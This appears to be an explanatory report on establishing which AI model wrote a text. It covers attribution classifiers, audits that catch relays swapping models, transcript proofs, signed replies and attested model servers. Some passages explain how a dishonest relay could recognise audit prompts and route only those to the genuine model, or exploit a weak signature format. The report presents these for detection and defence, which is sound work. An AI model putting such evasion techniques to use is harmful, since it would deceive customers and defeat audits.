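Most attribution classifiers are closed-set, meaning they always choose from a fixed list, and their confidence can be high even when the true author isn't on it. Suppose a classifier for five models gives a text a raw score of 4 for ChatGPT and 0 for each of the others. Softmax turns these scores into a 93% probability for ChatGPT, whoever wrote the text. That probability only measures how ChatGPT compares with the other four models. A classifier without a "human" option will also attribute a reporter's article to a model.

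Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of a classifier's training data to see how the classifier would label that model's texts. When they left out Grok, it labeled 82.8% of Grok's texts as ChatGPT's. A verifier can run the same test on its own list of candidate models to see which ones the classifier tends to name when the true source is missing.

An open-set classifier can also label a text "none of these". Ko and colleagues tried a simple rule with a version of ATLAS trained only on GPT, Claude and Gemini. It rejected a text if none of the three adapted models predicted it better than the original open model did. The rule rejected 68% of the texts from Falcon3 and 75% of those from Granite, two small models with no reported training on the three families' output. But it rejected at most 1.5% of the texts from any of 12 other models outside the three families, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro,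 Grok 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. It labeled 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts as Claude's. An agency or relay is much more likely to use one of these 12 models than Falcon3, so the rule fails on the models the newspaper most needs it to reject.

Image attribution has a similar weakness. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports that altered versions of a known generator were the hardest to identify as unknown.

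A verifier can also test a single model instead of choosing from a list. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand and Duenyas (2025) develop tests of whether a text came from a known model or an unknown source. They prove that the probabilities of a false attribution and a missed one both shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, even when the verifier can only sample from the model. The proof assumes that the unknown source is distinguishable from the known model, so it provides little assurance when the source closely imitates that model.

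Adding each new model to the list of candidates helps only until the next one appears. *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods also tend to get worse at recognizing old models as they learn new ones.

### Asking a frontier model for the author

A verifier can ask a leading language model to name a text's author without giving it a fixed list of candidates. Desai and colleagues did this with stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The judging models had no web access.

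| Judge | Right company: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right company: texts from eight others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 0.2% |

Even Fable named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The judges usually named an older model from the same company, probably because their training data included little text from the new ones.

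The judges' explanations describe each model's habits. GPT hedges its claims, and its news articles omit the comma before "and" in a list. Claude puts spaces around its dashes and tends toward dry humor. Gemini uses many adjectives and invents named sources in news stories. Copy editors would standardize the commas and dashes, which is another reason to test the article before editing it.

The judges' mistakes were consistent. The three best judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and by GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. If the newspaper tested equal numbers of articles by Claude and Kimi K3, a "Claude" verdict would be right only about 53% of the time.

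### Models trained on other models' output

Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's output, which could explain the resemblance. Fable had attributed 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot, so the confusion apparently began with a change in the newer model. Desai and colleagues also found more of Claude's particular habits in the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 than in those by their predecessors. They found few such habits in the texts by most other open models that the judges mistook for Claude, which suggests that the judges defaulted to a familiar name.

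Experiments confirm that training can transfer a style. After Sun and colleagues trained the base models Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two models' texts fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Ko and colleagues tested six models whose developers had disclosed a GPT, Claude or Gemini teacher. ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the correct teacher's family.

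These results are consistent with Modarres and colleagues' success in separating distilled models from their teachers. A classifier can often tell the two apart if it has samples of both, but if it has samples only of the teacher, it will tend to attribute the distilled model's text to the teacher.

### What a style match can support

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes keyed verification from attribution by similarity, and describes conclusions based on similarity as generally probabilistic. Like a classifier's flag for AI writing, a style match has no equivalent of a watermark test's p-value. Its error rate depends on every model and person who might write similarly. Imitating a style also requires no secret key. A user can ask GPT to write like Claude, but the resulting text won't carry a watermark made with Anthropic's key.

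A mismatch between Fable's attribution and the claimed model can be more informative than a match. In Desai and colleagues' test, Fable almost always recognized text from the three largest companies, but it often attributed other companies' text to them too. If it attributes an unedited article to GPT, the newspaper has good reason to question the agency's claim that Claude wrote it. The agency might explain the result by showing that GPT rewrote Claude's draft. If Fable attributes the article to Claude, the agency's claim is plausible, but the relay could have served Kimi K3 instead.

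Classifying several texts from the same source reduces the effect of random errors. Suppose a classifier is right 56% of the time, as it was after the heaviest editing, and spreads its errors evenly over the other seven models. If one model wrote 20 articles, the classifier would label about 11 correctly and attribute one or two to each of the other models. More texts don't correct a systematic error, though. If Kimi K3 wrote all 20 but wasn't one of the classifier's options, the classifier might label nearly all of them "Claude", and the wrong answer would look more certain than it would from one article.

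*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to test whether a particular model wrote most of the texts in a set, even if other sources wrote the rest. The test needs the probability that the model assigns to each text, so it suits open models. The researchers applied it to computer code.

The newspaper can learn from the pattern of labels even if every label is wrong. If nearly all the agency's articles up to September are labelled Claude, and later ones are split between GPT and Gemini, the agency has probably changed its model, instructions or editing. The newspaper could then ask for the API records from both periods.

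## Checking that an API serves the model it names

The agency's API records may name Claude as the source of the article, but the relay supplied that name along with the text. If the relay sent the request to a cheaper model, the records are wrong, and the agency may not know. A record of which model wrote a text is only as reliable as the endpoint, the address that received the request and returned the reply. Unlike the newspaper, the agency can send the endpoint any prompt and study the replies.

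*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of model substitution in a gray market for API access. It identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell closed models through the seller's own account without documenting where requests go. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers, mostly from regions such as China where providers restrict official access. Zhang and colleagues then audited 24 endpoints from three popular services. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from its replies, and three more differed substantially from the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through the three services.

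These figures don't describe relays in general, because the study left out services that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. An endpoint that passes an audit may switch models the next day.

### Substitution and ordinary differences in serving

A relay may answer every request with a model other than the one it names (full substitution) or do so for only some requests (partial substitution). Partial substitution saves less money but is much harder to detect.

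Honest providers also change a model's output. Many compress the model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization). They also choose a default temperature, discourage repeated words, or add their own system prompt, often without documenting it. Whether undisclosed compression counts as cheating depends on what the customer needs to know. A customer who only wants to know which model wrote an article can treat a compressed Llama as Llama, but a researcher who publishes its test scores may misreport the original model's ability.

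A watermark is another such difference. A tester could mistake it for a different model when comparing a relay's current Claude Sonnet 5 replies with replies saved from Anthropic's API in the summer, before Anthropic listed that model as watermarked.

### Comparing two sets of replies

The basic test compares the API's replies with replies from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set it up as follows:

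1. Choose prompts like those the API will handle in practice. The main experiments used 25 short openings from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from the API, and ten from the trusted reference at the same settings. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights running on the tester's own hardware.
3. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text.
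4. Add the average count for pairs within the reference set to the average for pairs within the API set, and subtract twice the average for pairs with one reply from each.
5. Get a p-value by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times, as the Red-Green test does with its cells.

Suppose two reference replies match at 8 positions on average, two API replies match at 9, and a reference reply and an API reply match at 6. The distance is 8 + 9 − 2 × 6 = 5. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

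With ten replies per prompt and a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked versions of five open models. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test caught every swap except some between close relatives in the Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

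An API can be flagged even if the company hasn't swapped the model. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But in one example, three of Perplexity's replies credited a book to St. Martin's Press in 1988, while the reference replies varied. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of lower entropy, which different sampling settings could produce with the same model.

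### Subtle and partial substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) examined how such audits perform when a provider tries to avoid detection. A classifier that can tell different models apart by their style was right only 49% to 52% of the time when choosing between a model and its 8-bit version, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also barely changed. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% after compression.

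Comparing replies word for word doesn't work as a test of which model an API serves, even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely token. Across 100 prompts, the output of commercial APIs never exactly matched that of the same models on the researchers' own machines, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, because even compressing a model changes them. But they varied somewhat between machines, and a tester needs the model's weights to know what the probabilities should be. As of March 2025, Anthropic's API didn't return them.

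The equality test failed to detect partial substitution. When 20% of the replies came from a compressed version of a large Llama model, the test flagged the endpoint only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an endpoint serving only the original model. With a smaller model, it flagged the endpoint less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the compressed version. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results against 8-bit compression, so the test's sensitivity evidently depends on the model and the details of the procedure.

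A small audit may not include any swapped replies. If a relay sends 10% of requests, chosen at random, to a different model, the chance that ten requests all reach the right model is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An audit of 200 requests would contain about 20 swapped replies, usually between 12 and 28. The tester still couldn't tell which replies were swapped, because the named model could also have written any one of them.

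The swapped replies also barely affect the average. Suppose the named model writes "gray" in 50% of its replies to a prompt and the substitute does so in 30%. A tester needs about 90 replies from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting full substitution at the 5% significance level. If only 10% of replies are swapped, the share of "gray" falls from 50% to 48%, and the tester needs about 9,800 replies from each source.

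### Prompts chosen to identify the model

A tester can also compare an endpoint with many known models to find which it resembles most, rather than checking it against a single reference. Asking the model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that SOLAR, an open model, answered "GPT-3", and one of Alibaba's Qwen models answered "DeepMind". Such mistakes often come from training on other models' output. A relay can also use the system prompt to set the name the model gives.

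Wrong answers can still help identify a model if they differ from model to model. LLMmap sends eight prompts that draw out such differences. Some ask who created the model or when its training data ends. Others request something harmful, raise a controversial question or mix several languages. A small classifier then compares the replies with replies collected earlier from each candidate model under many system prompts and sampling settings.

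LLMmap picked the correct model from a list of 42 in 95.3% of tests with all eight prompts and in about 90% with three. A tester can add a new model to the list without retraining the classifier, but accuracy on models added this way averaged 81%. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap in their audit of shadow APIs, where eleven of 24 endpoints failed. If all 24 had served the models they named and LLMmap had wrongly failed 19% of them, only four or five would be expected to fail.

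A relay that knows which prompts a test uses can interfere with the test. When Pasquini and colleagues had a service alter any reply that mentioned a model's name or refused a request, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of prompts restored its accuracy.

Fixed prompts also work less well when a service has a long system prompt or unusual settings. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) instead uses questions about the service's own subject. It gives candidate models the same questions, has them continue the service's replies, and compares their answers to follow-up questions. This method identified the correct model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time across 18 system prompts, 32.5 percentage points above the baseline method. An agency that audits its relay writes its own system prompt, so it needs such a method mainly if it suspects the relay of adding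 a hidden one.

### Random numbers as fingerprints

Models are poor at choosing at random, and different models favor different answers. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favors 47 and Llama 3.3 favors 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten such questions, including a random city, a favorite color and a coin toss, in four languages. Collecting about 326,000 answers cost less than $35.

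A tester can check an endpoint by comparing its answers with those from a trusted endpoint for the same model. If the two distributions are too far apart, the tester rejects the claim that the endpoint serves that model. At the threshold where the test rejected honest endpoints as often as it accepted impostors, both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight prompts and about 120 queries.

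An error rate of 7.3% is still high for accusing an operator of swapping models. If one endpoint in ten served the wrong model, only about 59% of the rejections would be correct. The test also paired models arbitrarily. A relay operator would more likely substitute a closely related model, which would be harder to detect.

The same model can also give different answers through different providers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Compression or updated weights could explain this. Bruckner also found that answers from Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, were as close to those from an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. Bruckner presents both results as statistical findings and does not allege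 fraud.

One reply can contain many such choices. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for 294 numbers between 1 and 355. A classifier then uses how often each number appears and how it relates to the ones before it. The classifier picked the right model out of 51 from one reply 92.7% of the time, and from four replies 97.1% of the time. When it was wrong, it usually picked another model from the same company.

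The classifier is closed-set, meaning it can only choose among the models it was trained on, so it would misidentify any other substitute as one of them. Meng and colleagues collected the replies through various interfaces without controlling the system prompts or settings, so it is unclear how well the method transfers between services. A relay could also easily detect a request for 294 instinctive numbers.

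### Counting unusual replies

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution that looks for individual replies the named model would be unlikely to write. The test, published in October, has five steps:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and keep one reply to each.
2. Run the named model locally to get its probabilities for every token in each reply. At each position, subtract the average surprisal the model expects (the entropy) from the surprisal of the actual token. Add up the differences and divide the sum by its standard deviation. Replies from the named model should score around zero.
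3. Find the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 at which the 200 scores add up to as close to zero as possible.
4. Count the replies that score above 3 at that temperature.
5. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, generate replies locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations and simulate many audits of each. For each configuration, find the count that 95% of its audits stay within, and use the highest of these counts.

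In the earlier sentence about cold weather, the expected surprisal was 1.65 bits and "cloudy" had 4.3, an excess of about 2.7. If every position in a 30-token reply had the same word probabilities, a score of 3 would require a total excess of about 14 bits. Five or six words as unlikely as "cloudy" would be enough if the rest had average surprisal.

The third step removes the effect of the provider's settings. A higher temperature makes all the replies more surprising, and the fitted temperature cancels this out, but a substitute's replies tend to stay unusual at any temperature. Without this step, the detection rate fell to zero in three of the four test groups. The thresholds were between 5 and 8 replies out of 200, so a swap of about 20 replies can be detected even if fewer than half of them stand out.

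Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They judged these endpoints honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check that each one applied the temperature setting. They collected 143,955 replies from these endpoints and from cheaper models used as substitutes. Some replies were at most 30 tokens long, and others were up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings. The test flagged each honest endpoint in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. To simulate cheating, they mixed real replies from a cheaper model with replies they had generated from the named one. The table gives the detection rates for 200 requests when 10% of the replies came from the substitute.

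| Named model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
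| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The three exceptions all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. Doubling the audit to 400 requests helped in two of them but not with the developer's longer replies, which the test missed almost every time, even when they made up a quarter of the batch. A relay could therefore keep serving the previous release undetected.

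The equality test did much worse at the same task. After Mei and colleagues adjusted its threshold to allow for the same honest configurations, it never detected 10% substitution in the main tests on short replies. A version closer to the original design also failed to detect two substitutes, even when they supplied a quarter of the replies.

API-TAIL can also flag a provider for reasons other than substitution. One provider openly adds its own system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. The tester also has to run the named model, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as Claude and GPT.

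### A cheaper test for relays

Another test from October 2026 can check closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colors. The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from an official API or another trusted endpoint, then 50 answers to each from the relay. A chi-squared test, the standard test for comparing counts in categories, gives a p-value for each prompt.

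The tester combines the five p-values by averaging tan[π(½ − *p*)] and converting the result back into a single p-value. This gives the most weight to the strongest evidence. If four prompts give uninformative p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. A single prompt can therefore expose a substitute that answers the other four like the named model.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 combinations of a named model and a substitute among 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The test clearly separated honest service from full substitution, even when both models came from the same company. For each of the four models whose error rates they examined in more detail, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were right at 250 requests.

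| | API-TAIL | Relay test |
|---|---|---|
| Models it can audit | Open models that the tester can run | Any model with a trusted endpoint |
| Requests per audit | 200 | 250 |
| API charges per audit | $0.007 to $0.155 | $0.003 to $0.048 |
| Other costs | 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU | $0.06 to $0.96, once per model, for reference answers |
| Names the substitute | No | Yes, from a list of candidates |
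| Estimates the share of swapped replies | No | Yes |

The relay test identifies the substitute by finding the candidate whose stored answers best match the relay's. In simulations of full substitution, it chose correctly 98% of the time with five answers per prompt and 99.9% with ten. For partial substitution, it looks for the best-fitting mixture of the named model and a candidate. When a relay sent half its requests to a substitute, the estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points after 250 requests and less than two after 2,500. The simulations drew on stored answers, so they don't show how well the test works on a live relay, and it would misidentify a substitute missing from its list of candidates.

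The main experiments measured detection only when every request was swapped. An agency that suspects its relay of swapping one request in ten can't rely on the 99.5% figure, because swapping a small share of answers changes the counts much less than swapping all of them.

The relay test is also sensitive to settings. Miao and colleagues had endpoints serve the right model with altered instructions, such as a request for lowercase answers or a particular output format. Changes of this size led the test to flag DeepSeek in at least 99% of audits. Claude tolerated minor changes better, but the test still flagged it in up to 31% of audits. If a relay fails, the agency should first ask whether the relay adds a system prompt or overrides the sampling settings. Miao and colleagues say that an auditor can't distinguish these causes from a swapped model using black-box replies alone.

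### When there is no trusted reference

For a closed model, the obvious reference is the provider's own API. But many customers use shadow APIs because they can't get official access, so they have no official replies to compare with. They could use fingerprints that someone else collected, but they would have to trust that person's source and assume the model hadn't changed since.

Even with official access, the comparison shows only whether the relay and the provider behave alike. If the provider serves a different model under the old name, a relay that forwards requests unchanged will still match it. A customer who has saved earlier replies from the provider's API can test for a change, but a new watermark or system prompt could also cause one.

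An enterprise with access to Anthropic's detector could also run it on long prose replies from a relay that claims to serve Claude. Many should test positive if the relay is honest, while a rival company's model would produce almost no positives. The enterprise would first need to test replies from Anthropic's own API to learn how many positives to expect. The check wouldn't reveal a relay that sold Claude Haiku as Claude Opus, since both carry the mark.

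### Relays that recognize an audit

A dishonest relay can look for test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Published sets of fixed prompts, like LLMmap's eight or the relay test's five, are the easiest to recognize. Cai and colleagues point out that the relay could also send benchmark questions to the genuine model and even supply the correct token probabilities. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit and scattering them among normal requests, but hasn't yet tested whether a reworded question produces the same pattern of answers.

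API-TAIL has an advantage here because it needs only one reply to each ordinary prompt. An agency that uses an open model could score the replies it has already received for real articles, so there would be no separate audit for the relay to detect. The agency would need to set the threshold using similar prompts.

### The origin of one reply

An audit tests a batch of requests, but the newspaper wants to know which model wrote one article. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that its relay swaps a tenth of requests and an 80% chance that it swaps none. The chance that the substitute wrote the article is then 2%. If the relay passes an audit with a detection rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 5%, that chance falls to about 0.8%. If it fails, the relay is probably cheating, but the chance that the substitute wrote this article is still only about 8%, because even a cheating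 relay would send nine requests in ten to the right model.

This calculation assumes that the relay swaps requests at random. Its operator would save more money by swapping long requests, and a feature article is longer than most audit replies. To establish which model answered a particular request, the agency would need evidence tied to that request, such as hardware attestation.

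## Proving that a text came from a particular API call

If the newspaper asks the agency to prove that its article came from Claude, the agency can show an invoice and the saved reply, a small file containing the article, the model's name and a request ID. But anyone with a text editor can change the file, and the invoice shows only that the agency paid for calls to Claude, not what text Claude returned.

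The encryption that protects the reply in transit doesn't help either. API replies travel over TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. The server proves its identity with a certificate, then agrees on secret keys with the customer. It uses these keys to encrypt each message and add a checksum that exposes tampering. As TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains, the customer holds the same keys, so it can alter a reply later and compute a valid checksum for the new version. The newspaper therefore can't rely on the checksum as the agency can, since only the agency knows that it didn't write the reply itself.

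### Transcript proofs

A customer can get better evidence without the provider's help by bringing a third party, called a notary, into the connection. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, designed one such protocol. TLSNotary, an open-source tool from a lab of the Ethereum Foundation, works in a similar way:

1. The agency and the notary jointly open a connection to the provider's API. They use multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from secret inputs without showing them to each other. Neither ever holds the complete keys.
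2. The agency sends its prompt and receives the reply. The notary takes part in the encryption but can't read the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript and to the server's identity. The agency can't change the transcript afterwards without breaking the commitment.
4. The agency shows the transcript to the newspaper, hiding its API key, the password for its account.
5. The newspaper checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate, then compares the article with the reply.

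In simplified terms, the checksum key is the sum of two numbers, one known to the agency and the other to the notary. Neither can compute a valid checksum alone, so the agency can't invent a reply unless the notary helps. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) says that a verifier who relies on a notary has to trust it absolutely. TLSNotary's *Introduction* suggests requiring signatures from several notaries. The newspaper could also act as the notary, but it would have to be online when the agency made the call, because nobody can produce a transcript proof for a reply that has already arrived.

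Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tested TLSNotary on commercial model APIs with replies of about 1 KB, or roughly 170 words. These are the average times in seconds:

| Model | Without a proof | First message with a proof | 32nd message with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o, through the relay RedPill | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

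Setting up the connection took about another 1.5 seconds. Later messages were slower because each request resends the whole conversation, but an agency may need only one call per article. The public notary in the test accepted up to 4 KB of requests and 16 KB of replies per session. A 1,000-token article fits within these limits, but a prompt that includes several pages of a reporter's notes does not. A notary the researchers ran themselves accepted 64 KB each way.

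These tests ran on cloud servers with very fast connections. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 2 KB reply took 3.6 seconds over fiber and 14.5 seconds over cable, because the customer must first upload about 30 MB of data for the joint computation. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster option, which took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. The customer then proves that the traffic belongs to a genuine session, using a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal the underlying data. However, an attacker who controls the network between the notary and the provider could redirect the connection to a fake server.

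### What a transcript proof leaves open

A transcript proof establishes that a particular server sent particular words, but not which model produced them. The reply usually includes a model name, but the server can put any name there. The newspaper has Anthropic's word that Claude produced the reply if the server belongs to Anthropic, but only the relay's word if it belongs to a relay. When Grigor and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the proof covered RedPill's server, not OpenAI's.

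The agency could also ask Claude to repeat a text that a person or another model had written, and the proof would still be genuine. The newspaper therefore needs to see the whole prompt, including any system prompt. TLSNotary lets the customer hide any part of the transcript, so the newspaper should accept redactions only of the API key and similar account details. The DECO paper describes a related trick, in which a customer reveals a genuine passage but hides the context that changes its meaning.

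Grigor and colleagues note that their system doesn't prevent a customer from presenting an old proof as new. If the date matters, the newspaper could give the agency a random phrase to include in the prompt, which would show that the call was made after the newspaper supplied the phrase.

TLSNotary also works only with TLS 1.2, not the newer TLS 1.3. The developers' roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. If a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, customers could no longer use TLSNotary with that provider's API.

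### Signed replies

A provider could remove the need for a notary by digitally signing its replies with a private key. Anyone could then check a signature with the matching public key, but couldn't use that key to create a new signature.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add signatures to existing APIs. The provider computes one hash from the request and another from the reply, then signs the two together. Many APIs send a reply in small chunks as the model writes it. AEX hashes each chunk and combines the result with a running hash of the earlier ones, so a missing, altered or reordered chunk changes the final hash.

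A provider's signature is still useful when the agency goes through a relay, because a relay that passes the signature on can't change the reply without invalidating the signature. If the relay has a legitimate reason to change the request, such as to add a system prompt, AEX lets it sign a receipt for the change. Guan says the signature doesn't prove which weights the provider used or that there was no hidden prompt.

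A signature authenticates only the content it covers. AEX, for example, lets a customer choose which parts of the request are signed, so a valid signature may not cover the prompt. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the documentation for a hosted model service called EigenAI, says that every reply carries a signature covering a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators.

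The same signature would also be valid for the prompt "Hello" and the output "WorldAI response here". An agency could therefore put a human-written paragraph at the end of its prompt and later present that paragraph as the start of the model's reply, and the signature would still be valid. Hashing the prompt and the output separately, as AEX does, prevents this.

### Searchable logs

An agency that wants to hide its use of AI won't save a transcript proof or show anyone a signature, but a provider's log of its outputs doesn't depend on the agency's cooperation. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed that providers store everything their models write and let people search it by meaning, so that a paraphrase would still lead to the original reply. A log of hashes would be simpler, but changing one character in the article would prevent a match.

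Searching by meaning can produce chance matches, and their number grows with the log. Suppose an unrelated reply has a one in a trillion chance of being matched to a human-written article. The article then has about a 1% chance of a false match in a log of 10 billion replies, and nearly a 10% chance in a log of 100 billion. A provider would have to make the search stricter as its log grew, and would then miss more paraphrases. Short, common texts such as a polite refusal could match thousands of replies however strict the search.

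The main problem is privacy, because the provider would have to keep what its model wrote for every customer, including medical and legal text. Even a search that returned only yes or no could reveal something private. For instance, an employer who received an anonymous complaint could find out whether a chatbot had helped write it. The provider could also use a log to identify which account made the call and when, but would probably disclose that only with the agency's consent or under a court order.

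In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) treats logging as a possible supplement to other methods. Puccetti suggests a central service where anyone could submit a text. The service would first check for signed metadata, then pass the text to each participating provider's detector.

### Why signed metadata doesn't follow plain text

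Content Credentials, the signed notes that Claude attaches to files, follow the C2PA industry standard. They are hard to forge and anyone can check them, but they are attached to the file rather than the text, so if the newspaper pastes text from a file into its own editing software, the credential isn't copied with it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the EU code's metadata requirement excludes free-form text for this reason.

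Most API text never carries a credential, because Anthropic adds one only when Claude creates a file. An intact credential shows only that Claude processed the file, not that it wrote the contents. Puccetti also points out that combining credentials with a watermark doesn't solve the problem completely, because someone could remove the credential and change the text's meaning while leaving enough of the watermark to make the provider look responsible.

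### Attested model servers

Unlike these methods, attestation can give independent evidence of which model ran, if the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the machine's owner. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A verifier compares this hash with the expected one for the published software and model weights.

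To tie the evidence to one reply, the software creates a signing key inside the protected environment. The hardware includes a hash of that key in its signed report, and the software uses the key to sign a receipt for each reply. Phala's *Signature*, the documentation for one such service, describes how customers can verify a receipt. They get a fresh hardware report, confirm that it covers the receipt's key, check the signature, and compare the hashes in the receipt with hashes of the exact request and reply.

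Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a model by running Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the server produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. They see adoption as a bigger obstacle than speed. A provider needs suitable hardware, and it must let outsiders inspect its software and give them a way to check the hash of the weights.

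That last requirement is a problem for closed models. Anthropic could publish a hash for Claude Opus 5.5, and attestation could show that every reply came from weights with that hash. This would expose a later substitution, or a relay that used other weights, but outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's claim that the hashed weights were Claude Opus 5.5.

A mathematical proof could replace trust in the chip maker. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to produce. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per token for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model. At that speed, a 1,000-token article would take more than four hours. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a faster approach, published in November, that proves individual API replies by spot-checking the calculations. It leaves normal serving unchanged and keeps the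 weights secret. In tests on five models, it rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honestly performed computation. The proof ties a reply to weights that the provider has committed to, so closed models have the same labeling problem.

### What attested services sell now

Several companies already sell attested access to models, mainly open ones. Tinfoil (2026) says it can prove exactly which model is running, and NEAR AI says that each request to its protected models returns a hardware-signed attestation. NanoGPT's *TEE verification* describes receipts that customers of this relay can get for replies served through RedPill. The details show how much can go wrong between the hardware and the customer:

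- NanoGPT normally rebuilds replies that aren't streamed, so they don't match the hash in the receipt. The customer has to request an "exact" reply, which isn't available for every model.
- In NanoGPT's tests, RedPill's receipts were gone within a day. An agency that waits for a dispute before fetching one will be too late.
- When RedPill passes a request to NEAR AI, its evidence covers NEAR AI's gateway but not the machine that runs the model. When it passes one to Tinfoil, its record has no hardware evidence at all.
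- On November 19, 2026, eight of NanoGPT's protected model listings were unavailable while their measurements awaited independent verification.

A valid attestation can also describe an unsafe system. *Is private inference real yet?*, an audit of these services, found in May 2026 that RedPill's Phala models ran on development software that let the operator log in remotely. The hardware could correctly report that this software was running, but an operator with that access might be able to interfere with the replies. A newspaper that can't read the software itself would have to rely on an expert.

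Each service also has its own receipt format. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes a common format that would bind the model's identity to hashes of the request and reply. A verifier could then check the receipt without depending on a particular platform.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

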